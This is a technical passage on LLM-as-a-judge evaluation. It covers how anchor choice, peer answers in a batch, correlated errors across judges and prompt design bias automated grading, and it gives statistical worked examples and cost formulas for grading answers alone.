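Comparing all pairs soon becomes expensive for a leaderboard too. Twenty-two models make 231 pairs, but comparing one of them, the *anchor*, with each of the others takes only 21 pairings. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, both use an anchor. Developers often choose a top model for this role because beating it sounds meaningful.

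Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, tested how much this choice matters. Five judges compared all pairs of 22 models on the 750 questions of Arena-Hard v2.0, a total of 866,250 comparisons. The researchers could then treat each model in turn as the anchor, rank the models using only comparisons with it, and check that ranking against the one from all pairs.

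OpenAI's o3, the strongest of the 22 models, was the worst anchor with every judge. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, the ranking that used o3 as the anchor had a Kendall correlation of 0.82 with the ranking from all pairs, so the two rankings ordered 21 of the 231 pairs of models differently. With Gemma 3 27B, a middling model, as the anchor, the correlation was 0.96 and only five pairs differed. Llama 4 Maverick, one of the weakest models, did almost as badly as o3. Agreement was highest with mid-ranked anchors and fell toward both ends of the ranking. The same pattern appeared with 11 models on AlpacaEval.

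The reason is *saturation*. On about 500 of the 750 questions, o3 beat all of its rivals. Suppose the Moon answer, with a quality of 6, and another answer, with a quality of 3, are each compared with an essay of quality 9. Both lose, so the verdicts don't show which is better. An opponent of quality 5 would separate them because it would lose to the Moon answer and beat the other. A very weak anchor has the same problem as a very strong one because every answer beats it. Similarly, a model learns nothing from a GRPO group in which all answers get the same reward.

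The Bradley-Terry formula shows how quickly the information disappears. Take two models with $e^s$ equal to 2 and 3, so that the better one wins 60% of their direct comparisons. Against three possible anchors on 750 questions, we would expect:

| Anchor's $e^s$ | Weaker model's win rate | Better model's win rate | Better model's extra wins | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 94% | 96% | 14 | 8 |
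| 2.45 | 45% | 55% | 76 | 19 |
| 50 | 4% | 6% | 14 | 8 |

With the middle anchor, the better model's lead is four times its standard error, so the ranking will almost certainly be right. With either extreme anchor, the lead is less than twice its standard error, and the models will be ranked in the wrong order by chance about one time in twenty. Most leaderboards contain models much closer together than these two.

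Don-Yehiya and colleagues measure an anchor's *informativeness* as the share of cases in which two models get different verdicts against it on the same question. This was 45% for o3 and 61% for o3 Mini, the most informative anchor. The judges distinguished clear losses from slight ones, which preserved some information about the margin. If they had reported only wins and losses, o3's informativeness would have been at most about 17%, because all its rivals lost to it on the same two thirds of the questions.

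Uninformative questions increase the number of questions a benchmark needs. The table gives the number required for an 80% chance of detecting that one model is better than another, using a one-sided test at the 5% level:

| Better model's share of informative questions | Informative questions needed | Total with o3 Mini as anchor | Total with o3 as anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 617 | 1,012 | 1,372 |
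| 60% | 153 | 251 | 341 |
| 65% | 67 | 110 | 149 |

Arena-Hard's 750 questions are enough to detect the larger differences but not a 55–45 split, even with the best anchor. A test that accounts for the margin of each verdict still needs about 930 questions to detect a difference of that size with an average anchor.

Saturation is a loss of information, not a contrast effect. The judge may assess both answers perfectly, but the verdict shows only which one lost. Adding more questions can make up for this lost information, but it won't remove a bias in the judge. However, saturation probably doesn't explain all of o3's poor performance as an anchor. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, informativeness accounted for 59% of the variation in how well the anchors' rankings matched the ranking from all pairs. Non-transitive preferences may account for some of the rest.

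The choice of anchor can matter as much as the choice of judge. Replacing the worst judge with the best raised the correlation with Chatbot Arena's human ranking by 0.18, while replacing the worst anchor with the best raised it by 0.18 to 0.31, depending on the judge. This comparison somewhat favors the anchors, since there were 22 of them and only five judges, and the best and worst of a larger group tend to lie further apart. Most anchors also gave fairly similar results. o3 was unusually poor, but it is the kind of model that developers tend to choose as an anchor.

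Don-Yehiya and colleagues recommend comparing all pairs when there are only three models, and otherwise choosing an anchor from the middle of the group. A trial with ten questions was enough to identify the least informative anchors. An anchor in the middle of today's models will be among the weakest once better models arrive, so a leaderboard's operators have to replace it from time to time. They also have to compare the old anchor with the new one to keep old and new ratings on the same scale.

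## Where LLM judges differ from managers and independent graders

The predictions about strong peers came from studies of people. LLM judges lack some of the features that shape human ratings, so some of those predictions need changing.

### What carries over from one answer to the next

Managers remember past performance, and students in Cassar and Ko's study still reacted to an excellent professor eight months later. If an LLM judge starts each call with no memory of earlier ones, a peer answer can affect a grade only through something in the prompt. Contrast effects should therefore end with the call instead of fading over months. A night's break brought the previous candidate's influence on interviewers close to zero, and a new call is a more complete break.

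However, developers can give the judge a memory by putting earlier results back into the prompt. A program that has a model revise an answer until it passes may show the judge the previous score. In the prior-score experiment in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, a note with a score below the pass mark lowered Claude 4.5 Sonnet's acceptance rate for the same texts by 22 percentage points and GPT-4.1's by 14. In a batch, the judge's own earlier verdicts are also in the prompt.

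Managers may also have to ration high grades. An LLM judge has no quota unless the prompt sets one, and if it grades answers in separate calls, it has no record of the high grades it has already given. Any rationing should therefore occur only within a batch.

Some managers have favourites, and LLM judges can similarly favour models that make the same mistakes they do. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) graded models' multiple-choice answers against a judge model's own answers instead of the answer key. This overstated the accuracy of models weaker than the judge, especially those from the same company, because a wrong answer counted as correct whenever the judge made the same mistake. It understated the accuracy of stronger models, whose correct answers were marked wrong when the judge erred. A judge may therefore rate a wrong peer answer as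 strong if it shares the error, so an experimenter who wants strong peers should not rely on the judge to identify them.

Managers also live with the consequences of their decisions. Brox and Lechner's football managers might keep a winning team together for practical reasons, while the journalists who graded the players had no such motive. An LLM judge is more like the journalists, so if it grades members of a successful team higher, we can more safely interpret the higher grades as a judgment about their work.

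A manager can watch people work together, but an LLM judge sees only the finished text and any record of the work included in the prompt. The credit it gives for a teammate's success should therefore depend heavily on that record. Experimenters can test this by adding or removing a log of who wrote what, whereas football researchers could not change what journalists saw.

The most useful difference is that we can rerun an LLM judge on the same answer with different peers, as Xie and Alanwar did. A manager who has rated someone beside a brilliant colleague can't forget that colleague. Studies of people therefore have to compare different people or different occasions, and rely on chance assignment or statistical adjustment to make the comparison fair. With an LLM judge, we can measure the effect of peers on each answer separately.

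### GPT-5-mini as a manager

Rilke and Sliwka (2026), in *When Algorithms Rate Performance*, tested directly whether an LLM rates people as a manager would. GPT-5-mini rated three groups: the chief executives of the S&P 500 companies, fictional job applicants, and workers who had typed out text from hard-to-read images. For each group, Rilke and Sliwka used two five-point scales. The verbal scale ran from "unsatisfactory" to "outstanding". The other asked which fifth of the group the person belonged to, so about 20% should get each grade. The table shows the percentage of people who got each grade when the model rated them one at a time:

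| Group and scale | 1 (worst) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 (best) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executives, verbal | 0.0 | 0.4 | 60.6 | 36.8 | 2.2 |
| Chief executives, fifths | 0.2 | 3.4 | 49.3 | 33.6 | 13.5 |
| Applicants, verbal | 0.2 | 16.3 | 19.1 | 40.8 | 23.7 |
| Applicants, fifths | 10.0 | 9.1 | 12.4 | 40.1 | 28.5 |
| Typists, verbal | 7.7 | 12.3 | 56.5 | 17.7 | 5.8 |
| Typists, fifths | 22.3 | 17.3 | 15.8 | 22.3 | 22.3 |

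The model's ratings of chief executives look much like those in real companies, where managers rarely use the two lowest grades and give most people a 3 or a 4. Even when the prompt defined a 1 as the worst fifth, the model gave a 1 to only one executive in 500.

Rilke and Sliwka then had the model rate executives in random groups of three or five. This spread the grades out, but in groups of five the model placed only 0.8% in the bottom fifth. The average grade also rose, from 3.4 to 3.6 on the verbal scale and by slightly less on the other. Range-frequency theory predicts the opposite, because a rater who tries to use all grades equally often should have an average near 3.

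There is no objective measure of how well a chief executive did, so the second study used applications of known quality. GPT-5-mini was instructed to write 540 short applications for three entry-level jobs, each at one of five quality levels. A separate instance of the same model then rated them without knowing the levels. On the verbal scale, it gave the lowest grade to 1% of the worst applications when it read them one at a time and to 40% when it read them in groups of five. On the scale of fifths, reading in groups of five brought each grade's share to between 15% and 24%.

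Here the applicants' average grade fell when the model rated them together, by 0.27 points on the verbal scale and 0.49 on the scale of fifths in groups of five. Rilke and Sliwka suggest that joint rating corrects whichever bias dominates when the model rates people separately. The executives' separate grades had clustered in the middle, so comparison let the model give more high ones. Many applicants had received inflated grades, which comparison lowered. This explanation fits both results, but they proposed it after seeing them, and two studies with opposite results can't test it.

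Joint rating also made the grades more accurate. On the scale of fifths, the average gap between an application's grade and its assigned level was 0.68 when the model rated each application alone and 0.53 when it rated them in groups of five. Rating in groups of three brought no detectable improvement on this scale.

A judge can grade more accurately in groups even if the other applications unduly influence its grades. Suppose a judge ranks five random applications perfectly, then gives the worst a 1, the next a 2 and so on. This is an extreme form of contrast because the grade depends entirely on rank, so the same application can get different grades in different groups. The average gap would be 0.59, since five random applications rarely include exactly one from each level, but that is still better than GPT-5-mini's 0.68 for separate ratings. GPT-5-mini's 0.53 in groups is better than perfect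 ranking could achieve, so it must have used more than rank.

Rilke and Sliwka's analyses relate a person's rating to group size, the scale and, for applicants, the quality of the application, but none isolates the quality of the others in the group. Because the groups were random and the quality levels known, the same data could show whether an application got a lower grade among better ones. A rough calculation suggests that groups of five on one scale would give an estimate with a standard error of about 0.03 grade points per point of peer quality, so a contrast effect as large as the professors' 0.2 would be easy to detect.

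### An objective standard and a bonus

The third study compared GPT-5-mini with human raters who had the same information. It used the typing experiment from *Social Preferences and the Informativeness of Subjective Performance Evaluations* (Kusterer and Sliwka, 2023). That paper is a later version of the study that tested shrinkage in human ratings. Each supervisor saw one worker's results on one of ten pages and rated the worker's overall performance from 0 to 100. Supervisors also knew that workers typed 42.5% of the images correctly on average, with a standard deviation of 15.5. Some supervisors knew that their rating would determine the worker's bonus.

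GPT-5-mini's ratings followed the formula

$$\text{rating} = 20.2 + 0.525\,s,$$

where $s$ is the percentage correct on the page it saw. This is almost exactly the shrinkage rule that a rational rater would use. It starts from the average of 42.5 and moves 52.5% of the way towards the observed result, so a worker with 3 correct images out of 10 gets a 36 instead of a 30. The page result explained 99% of the variation in the model's ratings and 27% of the variation in people's. People also used the page sensibly on average, but different supervisors gave very different ratings for the same result.

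When a bonus was at stake, people's ratings rose by almost 10 points, while the model's did not change. With the noise in the page result held fixed, the model's average error was smaller than people's by 9 points without a bonus and by 13 points with one.

Kusterer and Sliwka's theory explains the human leniency. It assumes that a supervisor weighs the worker's benefit against the accuracy of the rating, which leads to

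$$\text{rating} = \text{best estimate} + \frac{s_w\,(B + b)}{k + p}.$$

Here $s_w$ is how much the supervisor cares about the worker, $B$ is the bonus per rating point, and $b$ is the worker's pleasure in each point. In the denominator, $k$ is the supervisor's own desire to be accurate and $p$ is the reward for accuracy. GPT-5-mini behaved as if $s_w$ were zero. In the experiment, paying supervisors for accuracy reduced their leniency, as the formula predicts. But supervisors who were more generous towards others were not more lenient, and they spent more time on their ratings and were more accurate.

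The extra term doesn't contain the peers' performance, so this kind of leniency raises everyone's rating equally and doesn't cause contrast. LLMs lack this leniency, which removes one human bias but doesn't make their grades any more separable.

In the study, GPT-5-mini rated the typists one at a time, yet it divided them into fifths well, probably because the prompt gave the average and the spread. This suggests that describing typical answers to a judge could reduce contrast, because the judge would have less need to infer what is typical from the rest of the batch. However, Hida and colleagues found that telling Llama the true share of relevant studies changed none of its batch decisions.

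### Graders of very different severity

Organizations often use several graders because their errors partly cancel out. If four graders make independent errors, each with a variance of 1, the average of their grades has an error variance of 0.25. This requires that the graders share no bias and don't know each other's grades.

*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) examined whether LLMs behave like trained essay graders. Twelve models each graded 977 Portuguese practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national school-leaving exam, on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Eleven also graded 1,400 English school essays, each with scores from two trained human raters.

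On the Portuguese essays, the most lenient model gave 30 points more than the human graders on average, and the strictest gave 189 points less, a spread of 219 points. But the models agreed about equally well with the human graders on which essays were better, with correlations between 0.47 and 0.56. On the English essays, the gap between the strictest and most lenient models was 15–33% of the scale, while the two human raters differed by about 1%. The standard deviation of the models' severity was also 8 to 15 times that of the human raters, so the gap was not wider only because there were eleven models and two raters.

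Eleven of the twelve models graded the Portuguese essays more strictly than the human graders did, so LLM judges are not always lenient. Rilke and Sliwka suggest that GPT-5-mini was lenient about chief executives because it learned from human texts, which tend to be polite about people's performance. That explanation may be right for executives, but it doesn't apply to school essays.

Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, found that leniency depends on the model even when the judge is given the correct answer. Ten models checked 600 answers to very difficult questions against the verified answers, and their verdicts were right 96.5% of the time on average. Vaugrante and Hagendorff defined leniency as the share of a judge's errors in which it accepted a wrong answer, and changing the model shifted this share by up to 56 percentage points.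 A judge with 96.5% accuracy makes only about 21 errors in 600 verdicts, so even this shift affects few answers.

A judge's usual severity applies whatever the peers are like, so it is not a peer effect. But it can look like one if a strict model grades the strong batch and a lenient model grades the weak batch. Switching to a new version of the same model can cause the same confusion. When Sunkavalli replaced Claude Sonnet 4.5 with Sonnet 4.6, the average score for Portuguese essays fell by 133 points.

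Some LLM graders also compress the scale, scoring weak essays too high and strong essays too low. In the Portuguese data, they gave the weakest fifth 62 points more than the human graders did and the strongest fifth 216 points less. Part of this gap comes from error in the human scores, because an essay with a very low human score probably deserved a somewhat higher one. To avoid this, Sunkavalli sorted the English essays by one human rater's scores and compared the models' scores with the other rater's. Compression was clear in two of the four sets of essays, absent in one and reversed in the last.

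When a judge's scores fall in a narrow range, a contrast effect matters more than its size in points suggests. GPT-5-mini's separate verbal ratings of chief executives had a standard deviation of only 0.54, so a drop of 0.2 points would be more than a third of a standard deviation, enough to move an executive below many others.

Asking the same model to grade an essay again helps little. All twelve models gave consistent grades after one or two attempts, but more attempts did not make them as accurate as a second human rater. Repeated grading removed random variation but not each model's bias.

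### Judges that make the same mistakes

Using different models helps less than it would if their errors were independent. Kim and colleagues analyzed the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guesses. Shared errors were more common among models from the same company and among more accurate models, even those from different companies.

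A standard formula from survey statistics converts such correlations into a number of independent judges:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho},$$

where $n$ is the number of judges and $\rho$ is the average correlation between their errors. If $\rho$ is zero, every judge counts fully. If it is 1, the whole panel counts as one judge.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, calculated this for several panels that chose the better of two answers. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, did the same for nine models that decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither:

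| Panel | Judges | Error correlation | Effective judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open models, two prompts each | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Three Gemini models | 3 | 0.42 | 1.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Six leading models and the five small ones | 11 | 0.19 | 3.8 |
| Nine models from seven families (Kohli) | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |

The three leading models from different companies were the most accurate, at 92% on average, but their errors were also the most alike. All three were wrong together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would be. The errors of leading and small models had a correlation of only 0.07, so adding small models brought in more independent evidence. Even so, the majority of the three leading models was right more often (93.3%) than the panel of eleven (91.5%). When the effective number is low, agreement is weaker evidence than it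 seems, but the verdicts can still be accurate.

In Kohli's test, all nine models agreed on 319 of 1,000 items and were right on 90.9% of those 319. Judges with the same accuracy but independent errors would almost never be wrong when unanimous. On the full set, the majority was right on 72.0% of items, no better than the best single model. With independent errors, it would have been right on about 94%.

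Kohli also estimated that panels of human annotators have 4.0 to 5.8 effective judges and concluded that the problem is specific to LLMs. That comparison favors people because Kohli simulated each panel by drawing ten labels at random from the 100 people had given an item, which makes the annotators independent once the item is fixed. Kohli also treated the majority of those 100 labels as the correct answer, so a mistake that most people share would count as correct.

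### When a panel reads the same batch

In Kohli's test, each judge saw one item at a time, so other items in a batch did not cause the errors the judges shared. A panel of judges that grades the same batch can share an additional error, because all its members see the target answer beside the same peer answers.

Li and Ding (2026), in *Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges*, had Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 accept or reject 30 research proposals one at a time, in the same 200 random orders. Gemini accepted 73.0% of proposals that followed a rejection and 66.6% of those that followed an acceptance. Up to about three points of this gap could arise because a good proposal can't follow itself, so the proposals that come after an acceptance are slightly weaker on average. But when Li and Ding accounted for each proposal's quality, an acceptance still lowered the next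 proposal's chances in all three models.

If the judges agree that a proposal is strong, they will all accept it and then all be harder on the next one. A majority vote can increase this effect. Suppose three judges each have a 73.0% chance of accepting a proposal after a rejection and a 66.6% chance after an acceptance, and are otherwise independent. The majority then accepts a proposal 82.1% of the time after a rejection and 74.0% after an acceptance. The gap grows from 6.4 points for one judge to 8.1 for the panel.

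Averaging numerical grades does not increase a shared effect, but does not remove it either. Suppose the variance of each judge's error is 1, of which 0.4 comes from mistakes about the target that all the judges make in any batch, 0.3 from a reaction to this batch that they share, and 0.3 from the individual judge. The average of three judges has an error variance of

$$0.4 + 0.3 + \frac{0.3}{3} = 0.8.$$

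If each judge grades the target in a separate random batch, the judges' reactions to the batches also average out, and the variance falls to $0.4 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.6$. The mistakes that all the judges make regardless of the batch remain.

Li and Ding also found that the judges were stricter in some batches than in others, even though every batch contained the same proposals. For GPT-5.4-mini, a proposal with a 68% chance in a typical batch would have a 42% chance in a batch one standard deviation stricter and an 86% chance in a batch one standard deviation more lenient. If the three judges are strict in different batches, a panel would average out much of this variation. Since the proposals never changed, the experiment shows the influence of order and earlier verdicts, but not what happens when stronger proposals replace weaker ones.

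### Calibration committees

Many companies review their managers' ratings before making them final. A calibration committee of senior managers, often with the direct supervisors, compares ratings across teams, questions the supervisors about them and changes those that seem wrong. *How calibration committees can mitigate performance evaluation bias* (Grabner, Künneke and Moers, 2020) cites a survey in which more than half of companies had such a committee.

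The members of such a committee usually know different things. One has worked with the employee on a project, another has heard from a client, and a third knows how strict the supervisor tends to be. LLM judges on a panel normally receive the same text, so they can differ only in how they interpret it. Kusterer and Sliwka cite a laboratory experiment in which several supervisors, each with their own information, gave more accurate ratings than one supervisor with a single piece of information. One supervisor with several pieces of information also spread the ratings out more, which suggests that much of the advantage comes from having more information rather than more people.

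A committee can also see several teams at once, so someone may notice and correct a low rating given to an employee in an exceptionally strong team. Three LLMs that vote on one batch can't detect that it was unusually strong unless the prompt includes that information or they learned what typical answers look like in training. A reviewer that sees grades from many batches and rechecks some of the answers would be closer to a committee. Such a review could repeat the problem at a higher level, since a committee that measures every team against the best one may mark people down because another team is stronger.

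Committees can change how supervisors behave as well. Grabner and colleagues studied 952 supervisors at a professional services firm from 2010 to 2012. Supervisors whose ratings appeared inflated received lower ratings themselves, and those who distinguished more clearly between their employees were more likely to be promoted. The study didn't test whether the committee's corrections made individual ratings more accurate. Career incentives don't affect an LLM judge. Developers can replace it or train it further, but they have to find its errors first, and another model prone to the same errors may miss them.

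### Human findings that still make good hypotheses

The analogy with human raters remains useful for effects that depend only on the items in front of the rater. The clearest example is contrast with the previous candidate. Li and Ding's LLM judges became less likely to accept a proposal after accepting one, as grant interviewers did with candidates. For Claude Haiku 4.5, accepting a proposal reduced the odds of accepting the next by about two thirds, while acceptances two and three places earlier had weaker effects. This pattern doesn't fit a simple quota, but it could reflect either contrast or the gambler's fallacy. Li and Ding's statistical model can't separate the two because it includes whether the previous proposal was accepted but not how good it was.

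Human studies also suggest that peers matter most when the standard is vague and the case is borderline. LLM results so far agree. When the batch changed, star ratings of reviews rarely crossed the threshold, but judgments of harm and of short answers often did. GPT-5-mini came closest to a rational rater when it had a measurable result and knew the average. Similarity between the target and its peers may well matter for LLM judges too, since it strengthened contrast for professors and interviewees and doesn't depend on lasting memory.

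Findings that depend on a rater's life outside the task are poor guides to how LLM judges behave. Leniency out of sympathy, effects that last for months and the wish to protect one's own reputation have no obvious equivalent in a single LLM call. It is less clear whether giving people credit for their teammates' success belongs in this group. Journalists with no stake in the team gave such credit, so it may require only a shared result and uncertainty about who contributed what, and a prompt can contain both.

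## How to measure and reduce the influence of peer answers

A direct test would keep the target answer the same and replace the weak peer answers beside it with strong ones. This would need only a few thousand calls to a judge.

### An experiment with fixed targets

The experimenter starts with 100 questions and one target answer to each, ranging from poor to good. Each target needs four weak and four strong peers that answer the same question. People rather than the judge should rate the targets and peers. Strong answers tend to be longer and more polished, so the best way to make a weak peer is to take a strong one and change its facts. For example, a peer with the false claim that the Earth's shadow causes the Moon's phases can keep the length, structure and confident tone of a correct explanation.

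The judge then grades every target in five conditions:

- alone
- with four weak peers
- with two weak and two strong peers
- with four strong peers
- with the two weak and two strong peers again, but with reworded instructions

In the batches, the target answer appears in each of the five positions equally often, and the peer answers are in random order. The prompt should define the grades and tell the judge to grade each answer independently of the others. Otherwise the judge could reasonably grade on a curve.

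The reworded prompt shows how much grades change when the peer answers stay the same, and they can change a lot. When Vaugrante and Hagendorff varied their judges' prompts, accuracy hardly changed, but the kind of error did. Wrong answers that the judge accepted made up 81% of errors with a basic prompt and 52% with a long, detailed one.

Two more conditions would help explain an effect. In one, the peer answers are strong but address unrelated questions, so the judge has fewer legitimate reasons to change the target's grade. In the other, the judge reads all five answers but grades only the target, so its own earlier grades can't influence the result.

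### What the coefficient means

A regression on the three batch conditions with the original wording summarizes the effect:

$$Y_{ijs} = \alpha_i + \lambda_s + \beta\,\bar{q}_j + \varepsilon_{ijs}.$$

Here $Y_{ijs}$ is the score of target $i$ in position $s$ beside peer set $j$, and $\bar{q}_j$ is the average quality of those peers. The term $\alpha_i$ is specific to each target, so the regression compares a target's scores only with each other. The effect of position is $\lambda_s$, and $\varepsilon_{ijs}$ is noise. The coefficient $\beta$ is the change in the target's score for each one-point increase in average peer quality.

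A negative $\beta$ suggests contrast, and a positive one suggests assimilation. If $\beta$ is zero, the peers' quality may have no effect, or it may have opposite effects on different targets.

The scores in this table are invented. Two judges grade three targets with a true quality of 4, 6 and 8. The weak, mixed and strong peers average 3, 6 and 9 in quality.

| Judge (invented) | Target's quality | Alone | Weak peers | Mixed peers | Strong peers | Change per point |
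|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 4.6 | 5.5 | 4.5 | 3.4 | −0.35 |
| A | 6 | 6.3 | 7.4 | 6.2 | 4.4 | −0.50 |
| A | 8 | 8.0 | 8.8 | 7.9 | 6.7 | −0.35 |
| B | 4 | 5.0 | 5.2 | 4.7 | 4.0 | −0.20 |
| B | 6 | 6.4 | 6.4 | 6.3 | 6.4 | 0.00 |
| B | 8 | 7.2 | 7.0 | 7.6 | 8.2 | +0.20 |

Because the peer sets are equally spaced, the change per point is the score beside strong peers minus the score beside weak ones, divided by 6. Judge A's $\beta$ is the average of its three values, −0.40. Weak peers raised its grades above the solo scores, and strong peers lowered them by somewhat more. The average error relative to true quality rose from 0.3 points alone to about 1.2 points beside either weak or strong peers.

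Judge B's $\beta$ is zero, even though peer answers clearly affected its scores. Strong peers lowered the poor answer's score and raised the good one's, and the average error was 0.2 points with strong peers and 0.9 with weak ones. The strong answers seem to have helped this judge score more accurately. An experimenter should therefore estimate $\beta$ separately for good and poor targets, and check whether the scores moved towards the known quality.

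Before calling Judge A's −0.40 a distortion, we have to subtract the effect that a rational judge would show when correcting for its own leniency. With four peers and equal variances, this benchmark is −0.29. Estimating the variances gives a better benchmark than assuming they are equal. Suppose the quality of ordinary answers has a variance of 4, and the judge's errors on individual answers have a variance of 1. In mixed batches of five, the judge's average error per batch has a variance of 0.5. Individual errors account for $1/5 = 0.2$ of this, which leaves 0.3 for leniency shared by the whole batch. The benchmark is then −0.15, which would justify only 0.9 points of Judge A's 2.4-point fall. This figure is rough because a judge that already corrects for its leniency will show less of it.

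Adding targets improves the estimate faster than adding repetitions. Suppose a target's score beside the same peers has a standard deviation of 0.8 across calls, and the change per point has a standard deviation of 0.2 across targets. With 100 targets and five gradings in each condition, the standard error of $\beta$ is about 0.02. Ten gradings per condition would hardly reduce it, while 200 targets would reduce it to 0.015.

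### Why each prompt needs two calls

Random variation between calls doesn't bias $\beta$, but it inflates the number of changed decisions. If a judge passes or fails answers at random with equal probability, its decisions in the weak and strong batches will differ half the time, even though the peers have no influence. A second call with each prompt reveals this, because the judge's decisions on identical prompts also differ half the time. Only disagreement beyond that level can come from the peers.

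In *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges*, Feng, Meng and colleagues (2026) applied this correction to pairwise comparisons. They ran the judge several times on every combination of prompt wording and answer order. As a check, they labelled identical prompts as different wordings, so the true variance due to wording was zero. The usual estimate was 0.041, while the corrected one was −0.005. When they compared two judges, the correction reversed which one seemed to depend more on wording.

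Setting the temperature to zero makes a model choose its most likely output, but this doesn't remove the influence of peer answers and could increase it. When Feng and colleagues lowered the temperature of Qwen3.6-27B from 1 to 0, repeated calls agreed almost perfectly, but the corrected effect of wording rose almost fivefold. A judge that favors answer A 60% of the time under one wording and 40% under another will, at zero temperature, always choose A under the first and B under the second. Similarly, if strong peers reduce a target's chance of passing from 60% to 40%, a judge at zero temperature will always pass it among weak peers and always fail it among strong ones.

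### Voting over orders and batches

One remedy is to grade the same batch in several random orders and take the majority verdict for each answer. This averages out the effects of order and position, but not the influence of strong peers, because each answer is graded alongside the same peers in every order.

Xie and Alanwar measured how many of the flips between two random batches remain after such a vote:

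| Orders per batch | Flips that remain | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 1× |
| 3 | 71–76% | 3× |
| 5 | 60–69% | 5× |
| 9 | 52–60% | 9× |

The choice of peers only partly explains this slow progress. Their threshold model predicts that nine orders would leave 42–45% of the flips even if the choice of peers had no effect. Averaging over nine orders reduces the variance to a ninth but the flips only to about a third, and majority voting does worse because it ignores how close each score was to the pass mark. According to the model, 4.5–8.9% of all items would still get different decisions in two batches, however many orders were included in the vote.

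Training can make a model's judgments more consistent than voting can. Frohmann and colleagues fine-tuned models to reproduce a set of relevance scores, with a penalty whenever an item's score differed between two orders of the same prompt. When the trained model selected search results twice, using one order each time, the two selections overlapped by 84% on average. The untrained model reached only 71%, even when it averaged over ten orders. Averaging did slightly better when the task was to choose the best and worst responses to a prompt. The choice changed 64% of the time with averaging and 66% with the trained model. Training also made rankings more stable when some documents in the pool were replaced, although the model had never trained on such replacements. It reduces the influence of other items but isn't guaranteed to eliminate it.

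Voting over different batches changes the peers as well. Xie and Alanwar found that a single random batch disagreed with solo grading on 10.9–19.8% of decisions. Taking the majority vote of fifteen batches removed only about a fifth of this disagreement, leaving 8.4–17.8%. Part of the rest was a general shift in strictness, but the majority vote still disagreed on 7.9–13.5% after they adjusted the pass mark so that batches passed as many items as solo grading did.

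After the adjustment, solo verdicts differed from the majority verdict of thirteen batches 10.4% of the time, about as often as verdicts from one more batch did (11.0%). In this respect, grading an answer alone is like grading it in another batch, so the disagreement between solo and batch verdicts is not an error rate.

Regrouping also cannot correct for a pool that is strong as a whole. If every answer in an exam is excellent, a target has excellent peers in all fifteen batches, and the vote only reflects the grades the target receives alongside them.

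### Grading each answer alone

Grading each answer in its own prompt removes any influence from peer answers, whether it would raise or lower the score. Repeating long instructions in every prompt adds cost, but providers now offer *prompt caching*, which reduces that cost by storing the model's calculations for the start of a prompt and reusing them in later calls that begin with the same text.

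Xie and Alanwar give a formula for the cost. Let $S$ be the number of tokens in the shared instructions, $L$ the number in each answer, $k$ the batch size, and $c$ the price of a cached token as a fraction of the normal price. The input cost per answer, in normally priced tokens, is

$$\underbrace{cS + L}_{\text{alone, cached}} \qquad \underbrace{S/k + L}_{\text{batch, not cached}} \qquad \underbrace{cS/k + L}_{\text{batch, cached}}.$$

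Suppose the instructions take 5,000 tokens and each answer takes 500. Without a cache, grading one answer alone costs 5,500 tokens. Anthropic's *Prompt caching* gives a cached price of 0.025 times the normal one for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, 0.05 for Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, and 0.1 for other models. With batches of 25, the formula gives:

| Price of cached tokens | Alone, cached | Batch, not cached | Batch, cached |
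|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1,000 | 700 | 520 |
| 0.05 | 750 | 700 | 510 |
| 0.025 | 625 | 700 | 505 |

Grading each answer alone is cheaper than an uncached batch when $c$ is below $1/k$, or 0.04 in this example. A cached batch is always cheaper than either, but at the lowest price, grading alone costs only 24% more.

Anthropic charges 1.25 times the normal price to cache text for five minutes, which adds the price of about six tokens per answer if 1,000 answers share the instructions. Short instructions may not be cached, since OpenAI requires at least 1,024 tokens for GPT-5.6 and later models. All the shared text also has to come before the answer, so caching saves little if the grading instructions are at the end of the prompt.

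People who run their own models can put many answers in one prompt and still keep them separate. A transformer calculates how much attention each token pays to every earlier token. A *block attention mask* adds a number $M_{tu}$ to the attention score between token $t$ and token $u$:

$$M_{tu} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } u \text{ is in the instructions or in } t\text{'s own block,} \\ -\infty & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

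Each block contains one answer and its grade. An attention score of $-\infty$ becomes a weight of zero, so nothing in one block can affect another. The answers also have to share position numbers, as if each came directly after the instructions. Otherwise, a grade could still depend on where the answer appears in the prompt. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) uses such a mask to keep the options of a multiple-choice question apart, and *Intra-Prompt Parallel Decoding for Common-Context Question Answering* (2026) uses one for several questions about the same text. Some earlier methods separate only the inputs and let the model attend to all of them as it generates its output, so a judge built that way would not be separable.

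Grading each answer in a separate prompt may even improve the results. *Read Once, Answer Many* (2026) reports that answers can get worse when one prompt contains several questions about a text, with examples from two reading-comprehension tests. But a judge that sees only one answer also misses useful information in the others, such as the right length of the Moon's cycle, unless the instructions supply it.

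### Scored examples as a common yardstick

Graded examples in the instructions give a judge that scores one answer at a time something to compare it with. If every target gets the same examples, no target can gain an advantage from being compared with different answers than the others, although the examples may shift all the grades. The examples are also part of the text shared across prompts, so they can be cached to keep the added compute small.

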